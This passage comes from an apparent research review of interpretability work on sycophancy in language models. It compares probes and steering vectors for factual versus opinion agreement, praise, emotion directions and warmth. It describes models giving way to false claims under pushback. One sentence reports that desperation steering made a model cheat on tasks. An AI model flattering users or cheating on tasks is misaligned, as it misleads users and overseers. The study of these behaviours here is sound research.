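The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently. Their activations varied along directions that overlapped about half as much as those from random splits of the same data. Buchan's steering direction, however, was about equally close to both groups. The toy model predicts this, because averaging over true and false claims cancels t and leaves g, which is equally close to g − t and g + t. The fit is only rough, since most of his sycophantic topics were matters of taste, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that agreement on opinions and agreement on facts can have different directions.

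How well a direction detects or steers a behaviour also depends on the method used to find it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the Vennemeyer data on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared differences in means with logistic regression, which fits a boundary between two groups of examples. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour and differences in means were better at steering it. For sycophancy, differences in means were better at detection and logistic regression was better at steering, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions may therefore not be the best ones for changing the behaviour, even in the models they studied.

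### From compliments to comfort

In the study, the models could flatter more without agreeing more. This counts against one simple explanation of the Oxford results, that a model has a single direction for pleasing people and uses it whenever it says something nice. It also makes it more plausible that validation could have its own direction, but Vennemeyer and colleagues say they did not study validation, which they call a form of sycophancy.

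Praise and validation are different acts. *Sycophantic Praise*, a follow-up with the same lead author, gives an example of each. "I understand why you feel that way" validates an emotion without evaluating anyone, while "That is a brilliant insight" evaluates the user's contribution. Ye and colleagues also separate the two in their classification of sycophancy, where praise is directed at a person's traits or work and validation at their emotions.

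Praise and validation may still be related. *Sycophantic Praise* treats praise and the behaviours in ELEPHANT, which include validation, as more and less explicit forms of one tendency to affirm the user. ELEPHANT's measures also identified excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.76, so the behaviours tend to occur in the same replies. But this is evidence about text, and agreement and praise also often occur together in text, even though they appear to be separate directions inside the model.

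Validation is probably harder to separate from agreement than praise was, because validating the anger of the woman with flu can easily imply that her doctor was wrong to refuse her antibiotics. Whether a question is insightful has no bearing on whether 18 − 12 is 5.

Each reply in the experiment also ended with an explicit answer, and the researchers read the activations just after it. The model's position was already clear by then, so a compliment added no information about whether the reply agreed. In a conversation about a quarrel or an illness, a reply may never state a position, and its tone may be the best clue to one. Separate directions for praise and agreement in the experiment are therefore weak evidence that the two are separate in such conversations.

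Simple facts are also an unusual setting for studying praise. *Sycophantic Praise* reports that human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning, but in only 2.8% of its replies to school maths problems and none of its replies to economics questions. Most of the excessive praise was for the user's answer or argument rather than for the user. Calling an argument strong is much closer to agreeing with it than calling its author brilliant, but the steering test measured only how the model completed "you are".

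A natural next experiment would be to replace the compliments with validating sentences. A frightened user could make a true or false medical claim, and the reply could open with "I can see why you're scared", a neutral remark or a dismissive one. Following each opening with either agreement or correction would show whether comfort shifts the activations towards agreement even when the reply goes on to correct the user.

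The users in the existing datasets are calm professors asking about sums, cities and Spanish words. Warmth training did more damage in most of the Oxford models when the user was sad. Steering a model towards positive emotions has also made it agree with more false claims, while steering towards praise has not.

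## Agreement on facts and agreement on opinions

To separate warmth from agreement, a researcher first needs to know whether the model uses the same direction for agreeing with facts and agreeing with opinions. Vennemeyer and colleagues found their directions using checkable claims, but people who want comfort more often express opinions. If one direction covers both kinds of agreement, separating warmth from it would be enough, but if there are two, warmth could be tied to only one of them.

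Training can push agreement on facts and agreement on opinions in opposite directions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of small open models from the base model to the finished one. On maths and medical questions, the finished models abandoned right answers under pressure less often than the base models (43% against 66% in SmolLM3, for example). But agreement with users' opinions rose in every family, from about 72% to between 92% and 94%. The base models already often accepted users' premises, whereas emotional validation jumped when developers first trained the models on example conversations. The tests differ in format as well as subject, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against the idea that training raises or lowers a single tendency to agree.

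### Giving way under pushback

Baez and colleagues looked inside Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B for the difference between factual and opinion sycophancy. They define factual sycophancy as shifting from correcting a false claim to accepting it, and opinion sycophancy as shifting from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own.

GPT-5-mini wrote the openings of 3,000 conversations about facts and 3,000 about opinions. In one factual conversation, the user says that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects him. In one about opinions, the user complains that museums are turning art history into marketing, and the assistant defends them. The user then replies with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", which add no evidence. Gemma or Llama wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether it gave way. Among replies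 that took a clear position, Gemma gave way on 74% of the facts and 26% of the opinions, while Llama gave way on 34% of the facts and 44% of the opinions.

For each model and type of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't, matched for average length. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the reply and computed steering vectors as differences in means. Then they tested each probe and vector on the other type.

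This design is based on double dissociation, a concept from cognitive science. If a brain injury destroys a patient's speech but spares comprehension, the two abilities may be separate, or speech may be harder and fail first. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out the explanation that speech is just harder. In a language model, the equivalent evidence would be one intervention that changes factual sycophancy but not opinion sycophancy, and another that does the reverse.

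The table shows the results. The steering columns give the range, in percentage points, over which each vector moved the rate of sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophancy tested | AUROC, probe from same type | AUROC, probe from other type | Steering, vector from same type | Steering, vector from other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
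| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, agreement on facts and agreement on opinions are nearly interchangeable. The cosine between their steering vectors is 0.84, and each vector controls the other type of agreement about as well as its own. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11, and probes for one type transfer poorly to the other.

Llama shows only half of a double dissociation, because only the opinion vector was selective. It moved opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by almost as much, 19 points. The near-zero cosine between the two vectors does not reflect this asymmetry.

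A probe trained on both types of sycophancy at once scored 0.92 on each in Llama, but it could do this even if the two types had separate directions. For example, if factual sycophancy shifts the activations by (1, 0) and opinion sycophancy shifts them by (0, 1), a probe that adds the two numbers detects both. Someone who trained a probe only on the mixture would find one direction and could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

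The difference between the models matters for any attempt to isolate warmth. Suppose a researcher removes from a warmth direction everything it shares with the factual vector. The cosine between what remains and the opinion vector can still be as large as

√(1 − c²),

where c is the cosine between the factual and opinion vectors. That limit is 0.54 in Gemma and 0.99 in Llama. These are worst cases, but in Llama a warmth direction that is perfectly perpendicular to agreement on facts could be almost identical to the one for agreement on opinions.

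### What the probes may have learned

The probes may have relied partly on stock phrases. Baez and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the replies alone, and it did nearly as well as the probes, scoring 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma's replies contain phrases such as "You're right to push back", which fit conversations about either facts or opinions. The probes' good transfer in Gemma could therefore reflect shared wording, but the researchers didn't test whether the word classifier also transferred. The steering results are less open to this objection because the vectors changed whether the models gave way.

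The researchers did not measure tone. One of Gemma's replies in the opinion data, to a user who dislikes mathematics, includes the sentence "It's perfectly valid to feel that way". It counts as non-sycophantic because the model doesn't adopt his view. Replies in which the model gives in to the user often contain apologies. The vectors may therefore include some difference in tone, but its size and direction are unknown.

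Reading activations after the reply is also easier than predicting what the model will do. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tried to predict from the activations just before a reply whether a model would abandon a right answer to a trivia question. On the examples they had used to find it, their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.71 in Llama-3.2-1B. On new questions, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The same method detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUROC of 1, so the method worked. Baez and colleagues avoided this error by testing their probes on held-out conversations, but they applied the probes to replies in which the model had already given way or held firm.

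Aamir and Bin Adil also varied how the user pushed back, and emotional pushback had opposite effects on the two models. Llama switched to a wrong answer 52% of the time when the user said that the answer "really upsets me", compared with 38% after a plain "Are you sure?". Qwen switched 38% of the time for the upset user and 50% for the plain question. Both differences were statistically significant. A finding that distress makes a model more likely to switch to a wrong answer can therefore reverse in another model of similar size, though both models are tiny by current standards.

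### Testing both sides of a question

A model that agrees with an opinion may be deferring to the user or may favour that opinion anyway. Buchan distinguishes the two by testing both sides of each topic, a method he calls dual-stance evaluation. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time that films are better than books, which suggests a preference for books rather than sycophancy.

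Buchan's steering vector reduced agreement with established facts, but it reduced agreement far more on the sycophantic topics, where the model had sided with both users. The vector therefore didn't simply push the model towards "no". Before steering, the model had agreed about equally often with the facts and on the sycophantic topics, so the starting rates can't explain the gap.

For each topic, the lower of the model's rates of agreement with the two sides predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 across the original 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. Agreement seems easiest to remove where the model has no position of its own. The one exception was whether zoos are ethical. The model agreed with the two sides 73% and 87% of the time, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with the 72% the formula predicted.

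Buchan concludes that the distinction between sycophantic and factual agreement can be read from the activations but is not "writable" through them. This limit may apply only to his averaged vector, and he acknowledges that steering individual attention heads might work better. On Mistral-7B, his method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

He scored replies only as yes or no, not for tone, but he did vary how friendly the prompt was. The main prompt cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% before any steering. That fits the Oxford finding that a friendly persona increases agreement, but the neutral prompt also dropped the words "I think" and the request for a genuine opinion, so the change in friendliness may not explain the drop. Steering at half the usual strength reduced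 agreement with three established facts from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but only to 97% under the friendly one.

### Steering with a hundred directions, or with borrowed ones

If sycophancy has several parts, steering along several directions should control it better than steering along one. Baez and colleagues tried this in Llama. With one vector built from both factual and opinion sycophancy, the lowest rates they could reach without muddling the replies were 11% and 14%, respectively. With two vectors applied separately, they reached 9% and 7%. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the two vectors can be mixed in any proportion, including the roughly equal mixture that the single vector represents. The 9% and 7% may also come from different settings, so a developer might not get both at once.

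Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, went much further and used 100 to 150 directions. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. In each pair, the model's final answer either matched the user's wrong suggestion or resisted it. The researchers subtracted the activations and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these differences varied most. To steer, they split each activation, measured from the average difference μ, into a part s along those directions and a remainder r, and rescaled both:

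h′ = μ + β²s + βr.

Setting β to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 1.5 multiplies s by 2.25 and r by 1.5. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a higher β led fairly steadily to more honest answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the best of four other methods. The average shift in each direction was 15.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the other methods.

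This is weaker evidence for many directions than it seems. Chen and colleagues switched from adding a vector to rescaling the activation but never tried rescaling along a single direction, so the gain may come from the rescaling. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Using a different layer lowered the correlation to 0.18, and using a different number of directions lowered it to 0.09.

The method also carried over from factual questions to opinions and personal conflicts, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where Baez and colleagues' probes transferred poorly. Llama's share of honest replies rose from 53% to 60% on one open-ended benchmark and from 22% to 42% on the other. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which benchmark is which. Each test had only 30 examples per model, but the result fits with the unselective factual vector that Baez and colleagues found in the same model.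 Chen and colleagues classified replies as honest, sycophantic or neither, and did not score warmth.

A vector can also reduce agreement without coming from examples of agreement at all. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took vectors for general roles from an existing library. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual self. They compared three critical roles, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used philosophical opinions and measured

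log p(answer the user favours) − log p(other answer).

On average, the critical roles reduced this score 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen figure overstates the roles' effect, since random vectors of the same size produced about 40% of the roles' average effect in that model. The Judge vector also lowered Qwen's actual rate of agreement by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

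The role vectors all had cosines of at most 0.17 in magnitude with the purpose-built vector. As with Yap's vectors for tool use and risk, nearly perpendicular directions had a similar effect. This is possible because two perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a third direction that drives the behaviour.

The roles' names did not reliably indicate their effects. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from them did. In Gemma, steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator barely changed agreement. That would be encouraging if these roles had made the model warmer, but Kelkar and colleagues did not check. They labelled tone only by keywords and did not systematically test for praise. When steered towards Skeptic or Judge, Qwen still gave the right fact for all 16 factual claims, half of which were true, so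 at least these vectors didn't make it contradict everything.

### Agreement out of warmth

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided agreement by motive instead of subject. They had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but a probe identified the persona perfectly from the activations, which is unsurprising because the prompts described the personas. When only the situation suggested a motive, a probe was still right 96.7% of the time, but the situations then differed by motive, so the probe may have relied on those differences.

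All three kinds of agreement shared one dominant direction and differed only in weaker ones. Adding eight directions for the warm persona to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the persona's effect. Removing such directions from a warm run changed the output by less than 7%, so the model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour. Jain and colleagues did not include a persona that was warm but disagreed, so their results can't show whether the warm part can exist without the shared part.

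Two other studies give conflicting hints about tone. Yang and colleagues derived a sycophancy direction from single-letter answers, A or B, which have no tone. The training datasets that activated it most strongly tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while those that activated it least were drier. But the high-scoring data was also more subjective and often described named people. Chen and colleagues associate one end of their directions in Gemma-2-9B with compliance and the other with analytical language, and they found "pleasantly" and "happily" at the analytical end.

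## Positive-emotion directions and agreement with false claims

The word lists from Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues conflict, so they can't establish whether a cheerful tone leads to more agreement. Pushpita Das, a computational astrophysicist moving into AI safety, tested the link more directly in *The Geometry of Yes*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. Das steered two open models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, towards happiness, love and pride. Both became warmer and agreed with more false claims.

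The study follows earlier work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Das's summary, that work linked directions for loving, happy and calm to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. If that trade-off held in every model, reducing sycophancy this way would always make the model somewhat less kind.

### From short stories to directions

Das used 600 short stories, spread over 50 topics, for each of 21 emotions. Twelve of the emotions were basic, such as happy, calm and desperate, and nine involved compliance or avoiding conflict, such as approval-seeking and ashamed. Another 600 stories covered the same topics without the emotions.

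For each emotion, Das averaged the model's activations over every token of every story. That average, u, still reflects the topics and ordinary English prose, and the neutral stories help to remove both. Das used PCA to find the main directions of variation in the neutral stories' activations, p₁, p₂ and so on, kept enough of them to account for about half of that variation, and subtracted from u whatever lay along them:

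v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

This cleaning seems to help. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen2.5 models along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and measured how far the models' judgements of a text's sentiment shifted. The uncleaned direction shifted these judgements less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, while the cleaned one shifted them more.

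In both of Das's models, the emotions varied most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call valence. Other open models have the same axis. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 171 emotions and found that the axis had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

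To steer the models, Das averaged the emotion vectors within groups. The positive group contained happy, loving and proud, and the approval-seeking group contained approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. The directions for these two groups overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. A third group, containing ashamed, socially anxious and conflict-avoidant, lay on the unpleasant side. These models therefore represent wanting to please people very differently from being afraid of a quarrel, though both can make someone agree.

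### Scoring stance and tone

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 test prompts, 20 each about delusions, beliefs about unreality, bad business ideas, the correctness of code, and pseudoscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled each reply separately for stance (sycophantic, appropriate or refusal) and tone (warm, neutral or harsh), counting mere politeness as neutral. A warm correction like the one to the woman with flu could therefore be labeled both warm and appropriate.

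The stance label counts a reply as sycophantic if it "validates or agrees with" a false or questionable premise, so a judge might apply it to "I can see why you're scared", even if the reply only acknowledges a feeling. Das reports no comparison with human labels that would show how often this happened.

The prompts also don't measure how steering affects agreement with users who are right. Steering toward positive emotions may make a model agree more often whether or not the claim is true. In Buchan's work, steering Llama-3-8B against agreement had the opposite effect, making the model less likely to affirm that the moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism.

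### Happier, warmer and more agreeable

Das added the directions at layer 40, about 63% of the way through Qwen and 65% through Gemma. The largest push was half the typical length of an activation in Qwen and a fifth in Gemma, where stronger steering was unstable. Both are much larger than the pushes Khan and colleagues used, which never went above 5%.

Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards the positive group raised sycophancy and warmth in both models. Steering towards approval-seeking raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. Steering towards the negative group (afraid, angry, desperate, nervous and sad) mostly made the replies distressed, and eventually incoherent.

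The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness seen in Claude only partly carried over to Qwen and Gemma. When Das steered Qwen strongly away from positive emotion, its sycophancy collapsed and it became harsher. Gemma showed no harshness at any setting, so the trade-off seems to depend on the model.

Das also tested Qwen in longer conversations, where the user repeated the claim with some frustration and accused the model of being dismissive, without offering new evidence. Without steering, Qwen was more sycophantic in these conversations, but steering had similar effects.

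Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer the praise direction with little effect on agreement, but steering the positive-emotion direction changes both tone and agreement. That direction is for cheerfulness and affection, however, which are often not what emotional validation requires. To validate the woman with flu, a model has to recognize and acknowledge her fear, and a cheerful reply might do that badly. The study is therefore better evidence about warmth than about validation.

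Average rates also don't show how often the two traits occurred in the same reply. For example, if steering made 90% of replies warm and 60% sycophantic, at least 30% would be warm without being sycophantic. Each reply has both labels, so a cross-tabulation would show how many replies still corrected the user warmly after steering.

### Taking approval-seeking out of positive emotion

Das suspected that positive emotion raised sycophancy only because it was mixed up with a drive for approval, which training on human feedback might have instilled. Orthogonalization can test this. Let p and c be unit vectors for the positive and approval-seeking directions in Qwen. The cosine between them is 0.74.

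The part of c that lies along p is 0.74p. Subtracting it leaves c − 0.74p, which is perpendicular to p and has length √(1 − 0.74²), or about 0.67. Dividing by 0.67 restores the length to 1:

q = (c − 0.74p) / 0.67.

This q is approval-seeking without its positive part. Swapping the roles gives positive emotion without its approval-seeking part:

s = (p − 0.74c) / 0.67.

Steering along s still raised sycophancy in both models, but steering along q did not, and the replies stayed warm. Weaker steering can't explain the difference, because a step along c contains only 0.67 of a step along q. At the same strength, steering along q therefore applied about one and a half times as much of the component specific to approval-seeking as steering along c did, yet the 60-point rise in Qwen's sycophancy disappeared.

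Das concludes that approval-seeking is not what drives sycophancy in this decomposition. That goes a little too far, because the two leftover directions are not independent. Their cosine is −0.74, and rearranging the formulas gives

q = 0.67c − 0.74s.

A step along q therefore combines a step towards approval-seeking with a slightly larger step away from s, which raises sycophancy. The result could be flat because these two effects cancel.

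The subtraction may also remove much of the people-pleasing behaviour from q. People-pleasers in short stories presumably smile, compliment others and go along with them, and much of that behaviour may lie in the component they share with happy and loving characters. Without that component, q may represent something like a people-pleaser's insecurity without the behaviour that pleases others. Calling the component "positive emotion" is a choice, since it belongs to both groups. The result for s is harder to explain away, because s has no approval-seeking component at layer 40 and still made both models more sycophantic.

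### Does approval-seeking reduce sycophancy?

Das also makes the stronger claim that approval-seeking without its positive part lowers sycophancy. In Qwen, the sycophancy rate fell from about 20% to about 18%, a difference of two replies, given one reply to each of the 100 prompts.

The standard error, which measures how far a rate would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04,

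or 4 points. The drop is half of that. Comparing the same prompts with and without steering is more sensitive, but it doesn't rescue the claim. In the most favourable case, exactly two replies changed, both from sycophantic to appropriate. Two replies that were equally likely to change either way would both go in the same direction half the time. If more replies changed and partly cancelled out, the evidence would be weaker still.

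The gap between 80% for the whole approval-seeking direction and 18% for the leftover is about 11 standard errors, so the subtraction clearly removed the increase. Das reports a decline in Gemma too, but Gemma's baseline of 17% left little room for one. The longer conversations with Qwen are a better test because they start from a higher rate, and Das describes the overall pattern there as similar.

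A small decline in sycophancy might also be unrelated to approval-seeking. Kelkar and colleagues' random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B, but barely did in Gemma 2 27B. Some models apparently become less sycophantic under almost any perturbation. Das reports no comparison with random directions.

This uncertainty affects the study's most practical suggestion, that the leftover direction could reduce sycophancy while keeping replies warm. In Qwen's single-reply test, the tone stayed warm and the sycophancy rate stayed near 20%, which is about what a direction with no effect would produce. To show that the direction is useful, a researcher would have to steer a model that starts out much more sycophantic and compare the drop in sycophancy with the effect of random directions of the same size.

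### Pleasantness, intensity or just "yes"

Other evidence suggests that pleasantness does not always increase agreement. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived emotion directions from labelled human-written text instead of stories. They separated valence from arousal, which runs from calm to activated, steered Llama-3.1-8B along each, and gave it multiple-choice questions on which the user had already stated an opinion.

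On political questions, the model sided with the user 78% of the time, and steering it towards unpleasantness cut this to 47%. That fits Das's results. On a survey about language technology, however, steering towards unpleasantness lowered agreement only from 97% to 91%, while steering towards pleasantness lowered it to 85%. Arousal had more consistent effects. Steering towards lower arousal reduced agreement to 61% on the political questions and 84% on the survey, and steering towards higher arousal raised it to 84% on the political questions. Steering in random directions had little effect on agreement.

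The two studies may not conflict, because Das mostly used false or doubtful claims and free-form replies, while Sun and colleagues used opinions and fixed answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Baez and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, so positive emotion could affect one without affecting the other.

Still, given the arousal results, some of the effect in Das's study could come from intensity. The emotion groups could differ along the second main axis in Das's models, which may represent arousal, though Das did not check that axis against human ratings. The link between calm and sycophancy in Claude is evidence that intensity isn't the whole explanation.

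Sun and colleagues also propose that steering towards pleasantness directly makes words like "Yes" more likely, largely independently of any tendency to please the user. Words that open a compliant reply, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie in a more pleasant region of the model's emotion space than words that open a refusal, such as "can't". Their best evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. When they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while doing the same to 21 random words had no effect. They did not repeat this test for sycophancy.

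Yang and colleagues saw something similar. Under very strong steering towards sycophancy, their model tended to answer "Agree" even when the user's view called for "Disagree". They noticed because a third of the questions were of that type. A researcher could adapt Das's test in the same way, with users who deny something true and ask the model to reject it too. If happiness makes the model defer, the model should answer "no" as the users do, but if happiness only makes "yes" more likely, the model should contradict them more often.

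### What the stories and the layer contribute

The directions depend on how the stories depict each emotion. Hollowell used stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked 300 of them by hand, and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. But the directions represent emotions as Claude writes them in fiction, and these may be more stereotyped than emotions in real conversations.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, measured how much the choice of author matters. They had two small models each write a set of stories and then extracted directions from both models with both sets. The pleasantness axis correlated well with human ratings every time, peaking between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 with one set and never exceeded 0.21 with the other. Synthetic stories therefore seem adequate for deciding which emotions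 are pleasant, and much less reliable for judging whether intensity plays a part.

Steering at a single layer is probably a smaller problem. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found almost the same arrangement of emotions from layer 27 to layer 34 of 46, and Das steered at a similar relative depth. Das tried nearby layers and got much the same results, although steering in Qwen's late layers had no effect. But in Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the pleasantness axis was clearest before the middle of the network and then faded. A researcher who copied Das's choice of layer in that model might find a poor direction and wrongly conclude that emotion has no effect on agreement.

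A deeper problem is that stories about an emotion also describe situations. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion vectors may be proxies for how a model represents the kind of situation it is in. In a later Claude model, vectors for paranoia and perfectionism both led to more deliberation and fewer destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, but both suit a situation that calls for care. By the same reasoning, stories about happy, loving and proud people tend to be about things going well. Steering towards these emotions may lead the model to represent its situation as one where nothing needs correcting, and the warm tone may be a side effect.

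Emotion steering can change behaviour without changing tone. Peiris recounts that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat on tasks more often, though its writing showed no desperation. If tone and behaviour are that loosely linked, some other direction might make a model sound warm without making it more likely to agree.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to calling these representations "functional emotions". In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. They think the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. This criticism doesn't affect Das's measurements, since steering along a concept can also change behaviour. But if it is correct, the models' agreement can't be explained by a good mood.

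### Whether ordinary replies use these directions

Steering shows the effect of pushing a model towards happiness, which doesn't establish that happiness has anything to do with the sycophantic replies Qwen gives 20% of the time without steering. Das acknowledges this gap.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that it could be wide. A probe could use a tweet's scores on eight emotion directions to classify it as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Yet deleting those directions from the models' activations reduced accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than deleting random directions matched for their effect on the activations' size. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The models evidently had other ways to classify sentiment, and they may also have other routes to sycophancy.

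The same method would work on Das's question. A researcher could delete the positive-emotion direction from Qwen, separately delete random directions with an equally large effect on the activations, and compare how often the model agrees with false claims in each case. Steering away from happiness is a poor substitute, because it pushes the model past neutral into harshness, while deletion only removes the part of the activations that already lies along the direction.

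Das's leading guess is that instruction tuning and RLHF create the link between positive emotion and agreement by tying a positive tone to deference. The emotion directions probably come earlier, since Hollowell found them in a base model, but later training could still have connected them to agreement. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) reports a similar pattern for "addressivity", roughly how far language is directed at a particular listener. Features for it exist in both base and instruction-tuned models, but steering along them changed sycophancy consistently only in the tuned ones. Nobody has yet made that comparison for happiness. Running Das's experiment on the base versions of Qwen and Gemma would show whether the link predates instruction tuning and RLHF.

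## Steering a model to be warm and to disagree

A developer who wants a warm model that still corrects people could steer both traits at once by adding a direction for warmth and subtracting one for sycophancy. In October 2026, Remy Ogasawara and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. This is the most direct test so far of whether steering can separate the two traits, and the results are mostly discouraging. Subtracting sycophancy made the model much colder, and no method they tried restored its original warmth.

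The motivating case is a chatbot therapist, which should care about patients' feelings without agreeing to everything. In one example, a user who feels down wants to cheer up with ice cream. The model simply agrees when steered only towards sycophancy. When steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy, it remains understanding but mentions the drawbacks and suggests healthier alternatives. A developer would want the second reply, but this is only one example.

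### Five replies with the same content

To keep other differences out of the warmth direction, Ogasawara and colleagues built a dataset in which only the tone should differ. It has 1,000 prompts with five replies each, ranging from very cold to very warm, and uses the Oxford team's definition of warmth. All five replies to a prompt had to make the same factual claims, agree or disagree with the user to the same degree, express the same certainty and give the same advice. If the woman with flu were in the dataset, every reply would tell her that antibiotics won't help, from the very warm one with patience and concern to the very cold one with contempt.

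GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the first 300 sets of replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 700 in batches of 20, because larger batches came out too repetitive. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the replies without seeing their warmth labels and found all the required facts in 94.7% of them. Out of 6,100 checks for a required fact, the fact was missing or incomplete in 260 and contradicted in 12.

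In 503 of the sets, the correct answer contradicted something the user believed. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to check the replies in these sets, and it flagged none as endorsing the belief, however warm they were. The dataset therefore contains about 500 very warm replies that disagree with the user, a kind of reply that Ibrahim and colleagues suspect is rare in human writing. The researchers relied on such automated checks and did not review every reply by hand.

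The main flaw is that cold replies tend to be short, which the researchers only partly corrected. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of sets, and the average difference was 7.7 words. A classifier given only the word count sorted replies into cold, neutral and warm with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common class. Adding counts of characters, sentences, punctuation and pronouns raised this to 65.6%, not far below the 74.3% of a classifier that used the words themselves. But pronouns such as "we" are one of the ways people express warmth, so only some of that accuracy reflects a flaw.

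### Two directions from pairs of letters

The study finds its directions with the method developed in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). The method uses questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B. The researcher runs the model on each question once with "A" at the end and once with "B", then takes the difference in mean activations at the letter between the two kinds of answer. Assigning the letters at random averages out any difference between the letters themselves.

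The two answers for warmth were the very warm and very cold replies to the same prompt. For sycophancy, one answer matched an opinion the user had expressed. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a committed Sikh named Harjit asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. The sycophantic choice is that living by Sikh teachings is essential for spiritual fulfilment, and the other is that those teachings are a noble path but not the only one. The study therefore concerns agreement with opinions, which in some models has a different direction from agreement with false facts.

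Harjit would probably also find the sycophantic answer friendlier. The warmth data kept agreement fixed, but the sycophancy data did not control for warmth. To encourage sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues wrote a system prompt instructing the model to be "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", which combines both traits.

Ogasawara and colleagues scored the steered model in the same two-answer format. The sycophancy score is the percentage of questions on which the model gave the sycophantic answer a higher probability than the other answer. The warmth score is calculated the same way for the very warm reply. Choosing at random would give a score of about 50 on either.

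| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by "orthogonal" addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by orthogonal parameterized steering | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering away from sycophancy lowered warmth almost as much as it lowered sycophancy. A warmth score of 26.5 means that the model preferred the very cold reply for about three-quarters of the prompts, even though the warm reply gave the same advice and did not require the model to agree with anyone.

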